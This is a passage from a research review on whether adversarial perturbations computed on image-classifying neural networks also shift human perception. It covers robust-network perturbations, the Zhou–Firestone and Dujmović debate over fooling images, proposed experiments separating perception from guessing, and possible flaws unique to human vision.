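If a perturbation makes a photograph of an omelet look slightly more cat-like to people, one group could examine amplified pieces of the perturbation and mark any that suggest a cat. The researchers would then make three versions of the photograph: one with the full perturbation, one with only the marked pieces, and one with only the remainder. New participants would compare each version with an omelet photograph perturbed towards "truck" and answer both the cat question and the truck question, as in Experiment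 4.

If feature injection is the main cause, the remainder of the perturbation should have little influence. If people are instead responding to statistical patterns that they cannot recognise, the remainder should keep most of its influence. Removing any part also weakens the perturbation, so the experiment needs a control version with equally strong pieces removed, chosen from those in which nobody saw a cat.

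An experiment like this is feasible. In Experiment 4, people leaned towards the networks' choice by about 6 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3 points, a study would need about

2 × 0.25 × (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 4,400

answers for each version. (The 0.25 is the variance of a choice close to 50–50, and 2.8 is the multiplier for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level.) That is about 46 people answering 96 questions each. Differences between people and between pictures would raise the number, but each of the earlier comparison experiments had almost 400 participants.

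Deciding which pieces are recognisable would be harder, because that depends on how much the researchers amplify the perturbation and how many networks they average over. If brittle patterns are tiny pieces of noses and whiskers, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes, then removing the recognisable pieces would still leave cat features too small for anyone to identify. If the perturbation still influenced people's choices, that would be evidence against recognisable features as the cause, but small fragments of them could still explain the effect.

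The object-and-background test by Menn and colleagues comes fairly close, but it divided perturbations by location and measured only networks' responses. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) varies the content. It compares images with no added content, content unrelated to the target, a mixture of unrelated and target content, and content from the target, while keeping the original picture and the attack settings the same. This study also concerns transfer between models. Its analysis assumes that there is an ideal classifier that responds only to what an image really depicts, and that the evidence for the target never falls as the added content becomes more target-related. Researchers could test the second assumption on people by showing them the four versions and asking which looks most like the target.

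## Perturbations from networks trained to resist attack

Researchers can also compare perturbations from robust and ordinary networks at the same budget. Robust training discourages reliance on brittle patterns, so if the robust networks' perturbations influence people much more, that would suggest people respond mainly to robust features. Feature injection predicts this result. If the influence instead comes from brittle image statistics, or from a shared flaw that robust training removes, the robust networks' perturbations should influence people less.

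### Changing what people report

Gaziv and colleagues (2023) compared four versions of one network design. One was trained ordinarily, and the other three were trained to withstand total changes of 1, 3 and 10, respectively. The researchers attacked each version and showed the resulting pictures to 119 people recruited online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no mask after it, and the viewer then chose from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

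When untargeted attacks came from the network trained to withstand a change of 3, about 90% of reports no longer named the original category at a budget of 30. The ordinary network's perturbations had only a very weak effect. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, raising errors from 11.6% to 13.4% according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

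Someone who could make out nothing in the image and guessed among the nine categories would miss the original one 89% of the time, so the 90% figure doesn't show that people saw something new. The targeted attacks are more informative, because at the same budget people chose the attacker's target 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. With unaltered photographs, the error rate was 11.6%, which averages about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong categories. Damage to the image cannot explain such a large shift towards one particular answer.

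The ordinary network's targeted perturbations had no such effect. Neither did simple blending, in which the researchers moved each photograph in a straight line towards a real picture of the target. Two typical photographs are about 130 apart, so a change of 30 mixes in roughly 23% of the target picture. The robust network's perturbations were much more effective at the same size, presumably because they concentrated on the details that distinguish the target and reworked shapes already in the photograph.

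The effect also extended to images and categories not used in training. People chose the target for 55% of pictures that began as arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and for 70% of those that began as random noise, although the noise often did not become a convincing picture. The researchers also steered people towards new categories, such as koala and octopus, with somewhat less success. Some perturbations targeted two categories, such as frog and bird, and people's answers were divided between them.

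### How much robust training is needed

Gaziv and colleagues compared the networks by the smallest budget at which people chose the target more than 10% of the time. This budget was 9 for the network trained to withstand a change of 3, and 11 for the one trained at 10. For the network trained at 1, the rate did not pass 10% at any budget up to 30.

Stronger robust training is therefore not always better for this purpose. Weak training may leave too many brittle patterns for the attack to exploit, while very strong training may teach a network to ignore features that people use, as in Addepalli and colleagues' example of a frog with deer-like features.

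Gaziv and colleagues computed each perturbation on a single network, which weakens the comparison between robust and ordinary networks. Targeted perturbations from one ordinary network rarely transfer even to other networks, so these may have failed on people because they were too specific to the network used. A better control would compute perturbations on an ensemble of ordinary networks, with the same perturbation budget and the same nine-way task.

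The results from the weakly trained network make this objection less serious. On CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* found that targeted perturbations transferred best to other networks when they came from a slightly robust one. If general transferability were all that mattered, perturbations from the network trained at 1 should also have influenced people strongly. Influencing people seems to require changes that an attack produces only when the network has had more robust training.

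However, the experiment does not explain the much smaller effects in the earlier studies. A nine-way naming task would probably miss a bias of two percentage points in people's choices. Brittle patterns may still contribute to a slight preference between two nearly identical pictures, even if robust features account for large changes in what people report.

The budgets also differ greatly. Gaziv and colleagues attacked the network trained with a budget of 3 using changes up to ten times as large, which could reverse features that are robust at 3. This suggests that people respond to features that withstand small changes, and that larger changes can alter those features enough to affect what people report.

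### Whether the images still show their original class

A perturbation of size 30 may replace the dog in a photograph with a recognisable bird. Someone who then answers "bird" has described the new picture correctly.

In a follow-up at a budget of 20, Gaziv and colleagues found that the untargeted perturbations steered people away from the original category about as well when images were shown for 800 milliseconds as for 200. But 800 milliseconds is still short, and participants' choices among nine buttons don't show whether they saw a complete bird, a dog with some bird-like parts, or an unclear mixture.

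The human test by Bartoldson and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Their 8-level attack made the robust network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Three members of the research team classified those pictures, rated their confidence, and then classified the unaltered versions. Their average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked pictures. Practice may have widened the gap slightly, because they saw the unaltered versions second.

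The researchers added the AI model GPT-4 as a fourth judge. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these (about 280 pictures, or just under 3% of the whole test set), most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. Most of the others had no clear object. An attack on a strong robust network can therefore create a recognisable object of another class, but at this budget it more often leaves the original class visible or makes the picture ambiguous.

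Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a similar demonstration with a network that resists attack by processing each picture at several resolutions. A lecture audience choosing from a short list of options overwhelmingly labeled an altered picture of a house as a road, and an altered picture of a sea as a mountain. The changes were again no larger than 8 levels. Fort suggests that such attacks alter the features people use, but the evidence is two small pictures chosen from successful attacks.

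### Perturbations that help people

Robust networks can also be used to make a picture look more like its own category. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) changed animal photographs to increase a robust network's score for the correct answer. They showed each picture for 17 milliseconds and asked people to choose among 16 kinds of animal. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to as much as 84% at a budget of 20. Three standard methods of improving lighting and contrast had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more.

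This is hard to explain as damage to the image, or as a general increase in sharpness or contrast. The perturbations may have strengthened features of the right animal or weakened distracting ones. In one picture of an antelope, the network blurred or nearly erased some buffalo behind it.

A second experiment tested whether people could learn something useful from these perturbations. Talbot and colleagues taught novices to recognise four species of moth, using made-up names. One group trained on enhanced photographs, with a budget that started at 8 and fell gradually until the photographs were unaltered. That group and a control group then took a test on new, unaltered photographs. The enhanced group got 58% right and the control group 47%, where guessing would give 25%. For four kinds of skin lesion, the scores were 45% and 38%.

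The design resembles the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, with people in place of the second network. Training on the perturbations helped people to classify ordinary photographs, which it should not have done if the perturbations had only exploited a flaw in human vision. At least some of the features the network emphasised probably help to identify the real species. For example, it enlarged the distinctive wing spots of one moth.

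Part of the benefit came from moving from easy examples to hard ones. When the researchers shuffled the order, the moth score fell to 53% and the skin-lesion score to 39%. Only the moth score was still reliably above the control group's, so it is the better evidence that people learned from the enhanced features themselves. That result involved a robust network, so it does not show that the faint patterns from ordinary networks are useful to people.

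### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

If robust networks relied on the same features as people and weighed them in the same way, they should also classify ambiguous pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with pictures that two robust networks classified differently. They gave each network a different target, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other, and searched an image generator's inputs for a picture that each network would confidently classify as its own target. The generator kept the pictures fairly natural, and all of them contained object-like forms.

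The researchers used four networks and eight categories to make 1,008 pictures. Ten of the 60 participants judged each picture, choosing between the two target categories with no time limit and rating their confidence. The table gives the rate of agreement with individual people's choices.

| What the researchers compared with a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One of the four networks, on pictures made to set it against another | 48.6–51.3% |
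| The same four networks, on pictures made with other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks (average) | 67.3% |
| Another person (average) | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |

The average in the first row follows from the design. The two networks always disagreed, so anyone who agreed with one disagreed with the other, and agreement across the four networks had to average about 50%. A single network could still have stood out. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's probabilities, that network scored 85.5–87.9%. With people's actual choices, no network came close to that, even on pictures that all ten people classified alike or when people said they were certain.

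The 17 further networks give a fairer estimate of how often networks agree with people, because they played no part in making or choosing the pictures. They agreed with people well above chance, but clearly less often than people agreed with one another. The more robust networks agreed with people no more than the less robust ones did.

The researchers chose these pictures because robust networks disagreed about them, so the pictures are still unusually hard for such networks. The 67.3% therefore does not estimate how often robust networks and people agree about ordinary photographs. The study also included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether robust training had brought the robust networks closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments with small pictures in which people tended to side with a robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

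### Transfer without shared category boundaries

A category boundary is the place in image space where a system's answer changes from one category to another. As Reznik and colleagues point out, robust training does not directly constrain where these boundaries lie beyond a small distance from each training photograph. Perturbations can still transfer to people if the network and the human visual system share some features.

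A simple model shows how. Suppose that A, B and C are unrelated features that help to distinguish dogs from cats. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across pictures, and higher values point towards "dog". The network uses A and B, while people use A and C:

network's score = (A + B) / √2

people's score = (A + C) / √2.

The most efficient attack on the network raises A and B equally. To raise the network's score by 1, the attack has to raise each feature by about 0.71. Because people also use A, their score rises by 0.5. The perturbation therefore transfers to people, but it would have to be twice as large to shift their score by the same amount.

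The network and people disagree on unaltered pictures whenever B and C push strongly enough toward opposite answers. If the three features follow bell curves, the network and people agree on two-thirds of pictures.

Both numbers are close to the experimental ones. Gaziv and colleagues found that disrupting people's choices typically took about twice the perturbation needed to disrupt a second robust network equally, and the 17 networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time. The close match is partly luck, because the studies used different networks and pictures, and human answers vary by chance. But the model shows that the same partial overlap can produce both strong transfer and frequent disagreement.

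This limits what we can infer about people from robust networks. The networks' perturbations are good evidence that people use some of the same features as the networks (A in the model), but they do not show that people use all of those features or give them the same weight as the networks do.

Other comparisons point to partial overlap between robust networks and primate vision. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) altered photographs heavily while preserving a network's internal responses. People found the results easier to classify when the network was robust, so robust networks seem to tolerate more of the changes that people tolerate. The evidence from monkeys is mixed. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues used model-guided perturbations to change the activity of chosen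 neurons. However, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that robust training made networks more like one another without making them more like monkey visual cortex.

### How much of image space a category covers

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for the remaining differences. They define a network's version of a category, such as "cat", as the set of all images the network gives that label with more than 90% probability. To sample this set, they start from random noise and change it until the label's probability passes 90%. They then measure the number of independent directions in which the resulting images vary.

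Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where each λ is the variance of the images along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20. If nearly all the variation lies in one direction, it is close to 1.

| Collection of images | CIFAR-10 (3,072 pixel values) | ImageNet (150,528 pixel values) |
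|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one category | about 10 | about 20 |
| An ordinary network's category | about 3,060 | more than 130,000 |
| The most robust networks' categories | about 250 | lower than for an ordinary network |

The more dimensions a category has, the closer it lies to any picture. In a simplified model with oval-shaped categories, each extra dimension reduces the main part of the squared distance by 1/6. For pictures of CIFAR-10 size, the squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 for a category with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. An attack therefore needs only a small change to reach a category with many dimensions. Across 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the more robust ones had categories with fewer dimensions, and random noise had to change more to reach them.

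Samples from most of these categories look like noise to people, but in the most robust networks, a few samples from the categories with the fewest dimensions begin to look like horses, dogs or deer. This fits the results of Gaziv and colleagues, since an attack on a robust network has to make larger changes, which are more likely to form something recognisable. It also allows for many images that a robust network would assign to a category but a person would not.

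The comparison with people is weaker than it looks in the table, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe photographs and Salvatore and colleagues did not measure human judgements. People also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, participants chose the target for most pictures that had started as random noise. Such pictures keep much of their original noise, so they vary in far more ways than photographs do. A forced choice is a much weaker standard than confident recognition, but human categories are probably broader than the figures for photographs indicate.

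The sampling method also affects the result. Images that begin as noise and change only slightly will still vary in almost every direction. For the caption-matching network CLIP, a string of random letters produced a set with about as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom". The participation ratio therefore partly reflects how little noise has to change before a network classifies it as the target. That is relevant to attacks, but the ratio does not fully measure how a network or a person represents a category.

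Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks and people disagree even about pictures that people mostly classify the same way. The pictures came from a generator trained on photographs, so noise-like images cannot explain these disagreements either.

### Whether more human-like networks are more robust

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) approached the relation from the opposite direction, comparing the robustness of 118 networks with their scores on 106 benchmarks. The benchmarks measure similarity to recordings from primate brains, similarity to human behaviour, or performance on altered or unusual pictures. The attacks used budgets of a quarter, a half and one brightness level.

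Average similarity to people or brains predicted robustness only weakly. The brain benchmarks explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness between networks. The behavioural benchmarks explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and had no statistically significant relation to robustness at the other two. Individual behavioural benchmarks were often negatively correlated with robustness at the larger budgets, so networks that behaved more like people on those tests tended to be easier to fool.

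Some of the strongest positive correlations involved shape and texture. Networks with a stronger shape bias tended to be more robust. This agrees with the idea that robust networks depend more on visible structure, which people also use.

These are correlations among networks that differ in many ways, and the perturbation budgets were far below those in the experiments on people. Hoak and colleagues did not test whether robust training makes a given network more human-like. Their results suggest that a single score for human-likeness is a poor guide to which networks will produce perturbations that influence people. Whether a network relies on shape may be a better guide, but testing this would require showing the perturbations to people.

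## Seeing a resemblance and mistaking one thing for another

Perturbations from robust networks can change what people say a picture shows. Elsayed et al. and Veerabadran et al. found slight preferences, which are harder to interpret because a person can have several reasons for choosing "cat".

Three viewers may all choose "cat" over "truck" for a photograph of an omelet perturbed towards "cat", but for different reasons, which a forced choice does not record. The surface may actually look furrier to one viewer. Another may see an ordinary omelet and notice that a browned edge resembles an ear. The third may see no resemblance but guess that a rough, greyish patch goes better with "cat" than with "truck".

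Feature injection is a hypothesis about what the perturbation adds to the picture, so it is compatible with all three cases. Faint fur could change how the omelet looks, remind someone of a cat, or serve as a clue for a guess. Evidence that people are guessing therefore doesn't count against feature injection, and support for it doesn't show that anyone misperceived the picture.

The decision model used earlier shows why choices alone can't settle the matter. Let b be any leaning towards the target answer that does not come from a change in appearance. Then

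P(target) = Φ(s − e + b),

and the data reveal only the sum of s and b. Reversing the question cancels a leaning towards one of the two pictures, but not a guess about which picture has the more cat-like clue.

### Guessing a machine's answer

The distinction became important in a dispute over much less subtle images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 people online. In most of the experiments, participants were told that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways, and they had to guess the labels.

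Three experiments and a variant used 48 "fooling images", synthetic patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob that the network labelled a bagel. The other image sets were handwritten digits with some altered pixels, photographs with a small noisy patch near the border, computer-generated objects with altered surfaces, and patterns that looked like coloured television static.

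Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with it on average.

| Images and answer options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
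| Fooling images: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, but asking "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: pick one of eight images to match a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

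Zhou and Firestone worried that people might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" only because bagels are golden. They therefore asked people to choose between the machine's first and second choices of label. For the golden blob, the second choice was "pretzel". People still tended to favour the machine's first choice, which the researchers took as evidence that people appreciated deeper features of the images. They concluded more broadly that people and machines share some of the features they use, or can use, to connect an image with a label.

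They did not think that people spontaneously recognised most of the images. They suggested that the fooling images look like bagels and pinwheels in the way that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A standard classifier cannot express the difference between looking like something and appearing to be it, because it has to choose the best label on its list.

The "What is this?" version shows that agreement did not depend on asking people to imagine a machine, but not that people saw the object. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a 2019 blog post, points out that in both versions people may simply have been choosing what each image looked like.

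According to the same post, people probably agreed with the machine for different reasons on different image sets. The noisy patches often contained miniature pictures of the target, such as a fish or a milk jug, so people could recognise an object that was really there. With the altered digits, people answered "8" far more often than anything else, regardless of the machine's label. Stray strokes may make many digits look somewhat like an 8. People could have used that resemblance to guess, so their answers wouldn't be evidence that they saw the machine's digit.

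In the static experiment, people improved over the eight trials. Zhou and Firestone attributed this to practice, while the blog post suggests that people ruled out images they had already chosen. Elimination can't explain all of the agreement, because agreement was already about a quarter on the first trial, based on the trend line, which is roughly twice chance.

### How much agreement there was

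Dujmović and colleagues objected that the number of people above chance is a poor measure of how strongly they agreed with the machine. With 48 labels and 48 images, someone guessing at random will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The actual figures were 88% and 90%, but none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on even half of the images.

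Agreement also varied widely between images. It was at or below chance on 21 of the 48. A few of the others, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", plainly showed the object they were labelled as. On average, the machine's label was only the ninth or tenth most popular human answer.

Firestone reviewed the reply by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal *eLife*, which published the exchange. He compared the two measures to counting how many people lose weight on a diet and measuring how much they lose. His study was meant to test a claim that such images were "totally unrecognizable", and a count of people can refute that. Dujmović and colleagues answered that the paper had also made stronger claims, including "surprisingly universal agreement". Both measures are legitimate, but the average is more useful for judging how much people recognized in the images.

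A rough correction for guessing makes the averages easier to compare. If people either know the machine's answer or guess at random, the share they know is

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

For the fooling images, this gives 48% when the only alternative is a random label, but 8% when there are 47 alternatives. If people recognised a specific object in the image, the two figures should be much closer. A cue such as colour could produce this gap, because it often rules out one random label but rarely all 47. The difficulty of searching a long list probably also lowered the 8% figure.

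### Changing the images, options and attack

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments, each with about 200 people, to find out what the agreement depended on.

| What they varied | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options for ten fooling images | 49.8% agreement with random alternatives, 28.5% with alternatives that shared a visible cue | 25% |
| The image representing each category | Well above chance for the images judged most like their category, below chance for those judged least like it | 25% |
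| The network's training images and the method of generating patterns | About 26% for a network trained on ImageNet; 13.5% and 10.4% for one trained on handwritten digits | 10% |
| The attack: static-like images made by following a network's gradient | At chance, with no single image reliably above it | 33.3% |
| Transfer: images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike | Well above chance with random alternatives, slightly below it with competing ones | 25% |

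In the first experiment, the network labelled an image containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". The competing options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could include such a curve. After correction for guessing, people knew an estimated 33% of answers with random options and 5% with competing ones. The network was more than 99% confident in its label when choosing among all 1,000 available.

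Firestone objected that Dujmović and colleagues had picked alternative labels that looked right to them, so it was no surprise that other people preferred those labels too. The team acknowledged this risk and did not claim that agreement with the network would be near chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels. In their fifth experiment, they reduced the problem by first asking 20 other people to suggest three names for each image, then using the suggestions to guide their choice of competing labels. With these alternatives available, people chose the network's label slightly less often than chance.

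The second experiment also used selected images, the ones 100 people had picked as the most and least convincing of five for each category, so it doesn't estimate agreement for a typical image. But it shows that agreement about one picture of a roof or a penguin is poor evidence that people and networks share a general representation of either.

Firestone conceded that participants in the fourth experiment really did perform at chance, but suggested that the patterns might be too fine for human eyes. Participants may also have performed at chance because Dujmović and colleagues made each image to fool a single network, and targeted attacks of that kind often fail even on other networks. The fifth experiment is a fairer test because its images did transfer between networks.

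Zhou and Firestone conjectured that if an attack's noise is visible and transfers well, and the attacked system recognises ordinary pictures as accurately as people do, people will tend to judge that the images resemble their targets. The fifth experiment supports this when the alternatives are random and counts against it when they are competitive. A claim that an image resembles its target is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the comparison.

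### Cues that fit many categories

Dujmović and colleagues concluded that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour and curvature. In the review, Firestone said that he and Zhou had held this view all along. Dujmović and colleagues replied that Zhou and Firestone had designed the experiment with the machine's second choice to reject it, and the original paper's remark about "deeper features" supports this reply.

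A superficial cue is still real information. Its strength as evidence depends on the options:

evidence for the target = log [ P(cue | target) / P(cue | other option) ].

Suppose a glowing orange curve appears in 40% of volcano pictures, 40% of table-lamp pictures and 1% of penguin pictures. The curve favours "volcano" over "penguin" by 40 to 1 but gives no reason to prefer "volcano" to "table lamp". The s in the decision model therefore depends on the pair of labels being compared as well as on the perturbation.

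This shows that "feature injection" can mean two things. In the loose sense, a perturbation injects a feature if it adds anything that favours the target over the other option, as a patch of orange might. In the strict sense, it must add a category feature of the target. A patch of orange doesn't meet this test, because people can recognise orange but it belongs to no particular category. Most of the agreement on the fooling images supports only the loose sense, while the miniature fish and milk jugs support the strict one.

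Choices between similar categories are a better test for category features, because a general impression of roughness would hardly favour "cat" over "dog". Elsayed and colleagues found that adversarial images shifted people's choices between cat and dog when neither answer was right. This is better evidence for category features than a preference between an animal and a manufactured object. Still, a cue such as coat colour could distinguish two animals without showing a recognisable part of either.

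### Which criticisms apply to subtle perturbations

The objection to counting how many people performed above chance barely applies to Veerabadran and colleagues, who reported average preferences and said the effect was small. Image selection is also less of a problem, because they found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the average result. The concern that choices depend on the answer options does apply, because nobody knows whether people would still favour "cat" if the question offered several other furry animals.

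Educated guessing is less plausible for subtle perturbations, though not impossible. Veerabadran and colleagues note that the changes in the earlier images were obvious enough that a person could work out how someone else would answer. A faint, noise-like pattern on an omelet gives a person much less to reason from. Menn and colleagues found hidden shapes, but people identified them only after averaging and amplification. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even in a forced choice.

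Dujmović and colleagues interpret the brief-viewing results as a small effect of superficial features. That fits the data, but their own experiments can't confirm it. In those experiments, they identified plausible cues by looking at the images and then offered options that shared them. With a subtle perturbation, researchers would first have to find the cue.

### Separating perception from guessing

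Detection tasks can show whether people had a visible cue to guess from. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. They did poorly with the smallest perturbations, but identified most of the perturbed pictures at 4 levels and over 80% at 8. People did much worse at 8 levels in the detection test described earlier, which used different attacks and pictures. Visibility therefore has to be measured on the same pictures that people categorise.

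If people still preferred the target when they could not tell a perturbed picture from an unaltered one, deliberate guessing from a visible cue would be unlikely to explain their choice. The preference at 2 levels is the most likely to meet this condition. But if people could tell the pictures apart, that would not show what they thought the change depicted.

Free naming addresses that gap. The names people suggested for the fooling images pointed to competing categories that others found at least as convincing as the network's label. Free naming is less informative for a subtly perturbed photograph, because nearly everyone will name its original subject. Their answers would show that they hadn't mistaken an omelet for a cat, but not whether they had noticed a resemblance. It would be better to ask people to describe how two versions of the photograph differ, then test whether others can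 identify the target from those descriptions.

Confidence ratings may help separate a change in appearance from a change in how people decide. Gallagher, Suddendorf and Arnold (2019), in *Confidence as a diagnostic tool for perceptual aftereffects*, collected both choices and confidence in experiments on the direction of motion. A change in how a stimulus looks should move both the point where choices split evenly and the point where people are least sure, while a bias in the decision should mainly move the first.

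Studies of other visual effects have found both patterns. *The implied motion aftereffect changes decisions, but not confidence* reports a shift in choices alone. In *Negative affect interacts with perceptual affective biases*, looking at certain faces changed how people judged later ones, and their uncertainty shifted along with their choices, which suggests a change in perception.

Researchers could apply this to perturbations with a series of pictures that changes gradually from a cat to a dog. Let x be the evidence for "dog" in each picture before the perturbation. If the perturbation adds s to that evidence and people also lean towards answering "dog" by b, then

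choices split evenly at x = −(s + b), and people are least sure at x = −s.

The difference between the two points gives b. This assumes that confidence depends on how the picture looks and not on the leaning, which is only approximately true. The difference also would not distinguish a changed appearance from a noticed resemblance, since a visible hint of a muzzle could make someone more confident without making the cat look like a dog.

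The main studies of subtle perturbations have no comparable confidence data. Elsayed and colleagues treated fast responses as a sign of confidence, which is indirect. Reznik and colleagues asked people whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing, but about newly generated pictures. When they took these ratings and the strength of the networks' predictions into account, they found a weak correspondence between people and the two convolutional networks that had not appeared in a simple count of matching choices.

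Another option is to let people decline to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes a pilot with only five people, who could press a "cannot tell" button when shown heavily altered pictures that a network still classified correctly. For subtle perturbations, the button could remove the answers researchers want to study, because people who are influenced without noticing anything would probably press it. Researchers could instead keep the forced choice and ask after each answer whether it was a guess. If people still favoured the target when they said they were guessing, a consciously noticed resemblance would be a less likely explanation, although some people say they are guessing when they have a weak hunch.

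## Flaws in human vision that transfer could not reveal

The subtle perturbations in the human experiments all came from attacks on neural networks. Such attacks can reveal weaknesses that people share with networks, but they are poorly suited to finding those that only people have.

### The selection argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. A perturbation that exploits one network's private bugs does not affect other systems.
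2. Researchers compute perturbations on networks, so a perturbation can affect people only if it transfers.
3. Perturbations that affect people are therefore more likely than others to contain predictive features.
4. A bug that exists only in human vision would stay hidden, because no attack on a network aims at it.

Nakkiran's results suggest how strong this selection can be. Standard perturbations fooled a newly trained network about 65 times as often as deliberately isolated bugs did. If an attacker started with equal numbers of each, about 98% of the successful transfers would come from the standard ones. Elsayed and colleagues selected even more strictly, keeping only perturbations that fooled all ten of their networks.

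An attack designed for a network is also very unlikely to exploit a flaw in human vision by accident. If human vision were vulnerable to one fine pattern of plus and minus signs across a 224×224-pixel image, a perturbation designed for something else would typically shift that pattern's score only about 1/388 as far as one designed for it. So people could have a flaw as severe as any network's without these experiments revealing it.

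The claim that bugs do not transfer is the weakest part of the argument. Nakkiran and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* both identified bugs by their failure to transfer between very similar networks, so neither could have recognised a bug that many systems share.

Veerabadran and colleagues note that a perturbation designed for a convolutional network may also fool a very different system, such as a decision tree, which classifies by a series of simple tests. Shared predictive features could explain this, but so could a shared flaw. The selection argument therefore makes bugs specific to the network an unlikely cause of the human results, but it is not evidence against a shared flaw.

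### Why people might have bugs of their own

Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it sometimes fails on noisy pictures. For example, suppose that the boundary between two categories is flat, and that random noise with a standard deviation of σ on each of a picture's 150,528 numbers pushes the picture across it 1% of the time. The boundary must then be 2.33σ away, while the total size of the noise is about 388σ. A change straight toward the boundary could therefore cross it at about 1/167 of the noise's size.

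People make mistakes on noisy pictures, but some of these come from inattention or variation within the viewer. Nobody knows whether human category boundaries are flat enough for the calculation to apply. Even if it does, people and networks need not be vulnerable to the same images, as Veerabadran and colleagues point out.

Finding the right direction for a particular person would require the gradient of that person's answers, which nobody can read from a brain. Estimating it by changing one number at a time would take 150,528 trials for a single picture, or about 84 hours at two seconds each, and the effect of each change would be far too small to detect in one answer. Random search is also unlikely to come close to the worst case in so many dimensions.

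In a review of neural networks as models of biological vision, Kriegeskorte (2015) suggested that individual people may have their own vulnerabilities. Such a vulnerability would be the human equivalent of a flaw specific to one network, and a pattern that exploited it would mislead one viewer but few others. The main human studies average over many people, so they would probably miss the effect even if they happened to show the right pattern.

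Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human*, came closer to testing individuals. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people about generated digits, many of them ambiguous, and tuned a network to each person. For 241 of the 246, the personal network predicted answers better than a network tuned to the whole group, with an average improvement of about 5 percentage points. They then used pairs of personal networks to generate digits meant to make the two people disagree, and these were more successful than a random baseline.

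These results show that people differ in predictable ways, but not that anyone has a flaw in their vision. If one person reads a half-formed digit as a 3 and another reads it as a 5, both may be responding to strokes that are really there.

### Altering faces with a model of monkey neurons

Another approach is to attack a model of the brain. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) recorded 22 neurons in a monkey's face patches, areas that respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. They fitted a network to the neurons' responses to about 1,000 pictures, then altered photographs of human faces until the network predicted the responses that monkey faces normally produce.

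For comparison, they also blended in a real face from the target category, used a network trained to translate one kind of face into the other, and ran a standard attack on an ensemble of 14 networks. They tested changes with a root-mean-square size of 14 to 28 brightness levels. People saw each picture for at least a second, with no visual mask, and chose between two categories.

The table gives the method that worked best on people at the largest change, and the size of change needed to succeed half the time. The network figures are for the ensemble attack. Yuan and colleagues reported squared changes, which the table converts to brightness levels.

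| Intended change | Best result in people | Change needed for people | Change needed for networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 64%, model of neurons | 27 levels | 1.4 levels |
| Monkey face to human face | 77%, blending after alignment | 23 levels | 2.1 levels |
| Noise to human face | 94%, blending | 8 levels (extrapolated) | 73 levels |

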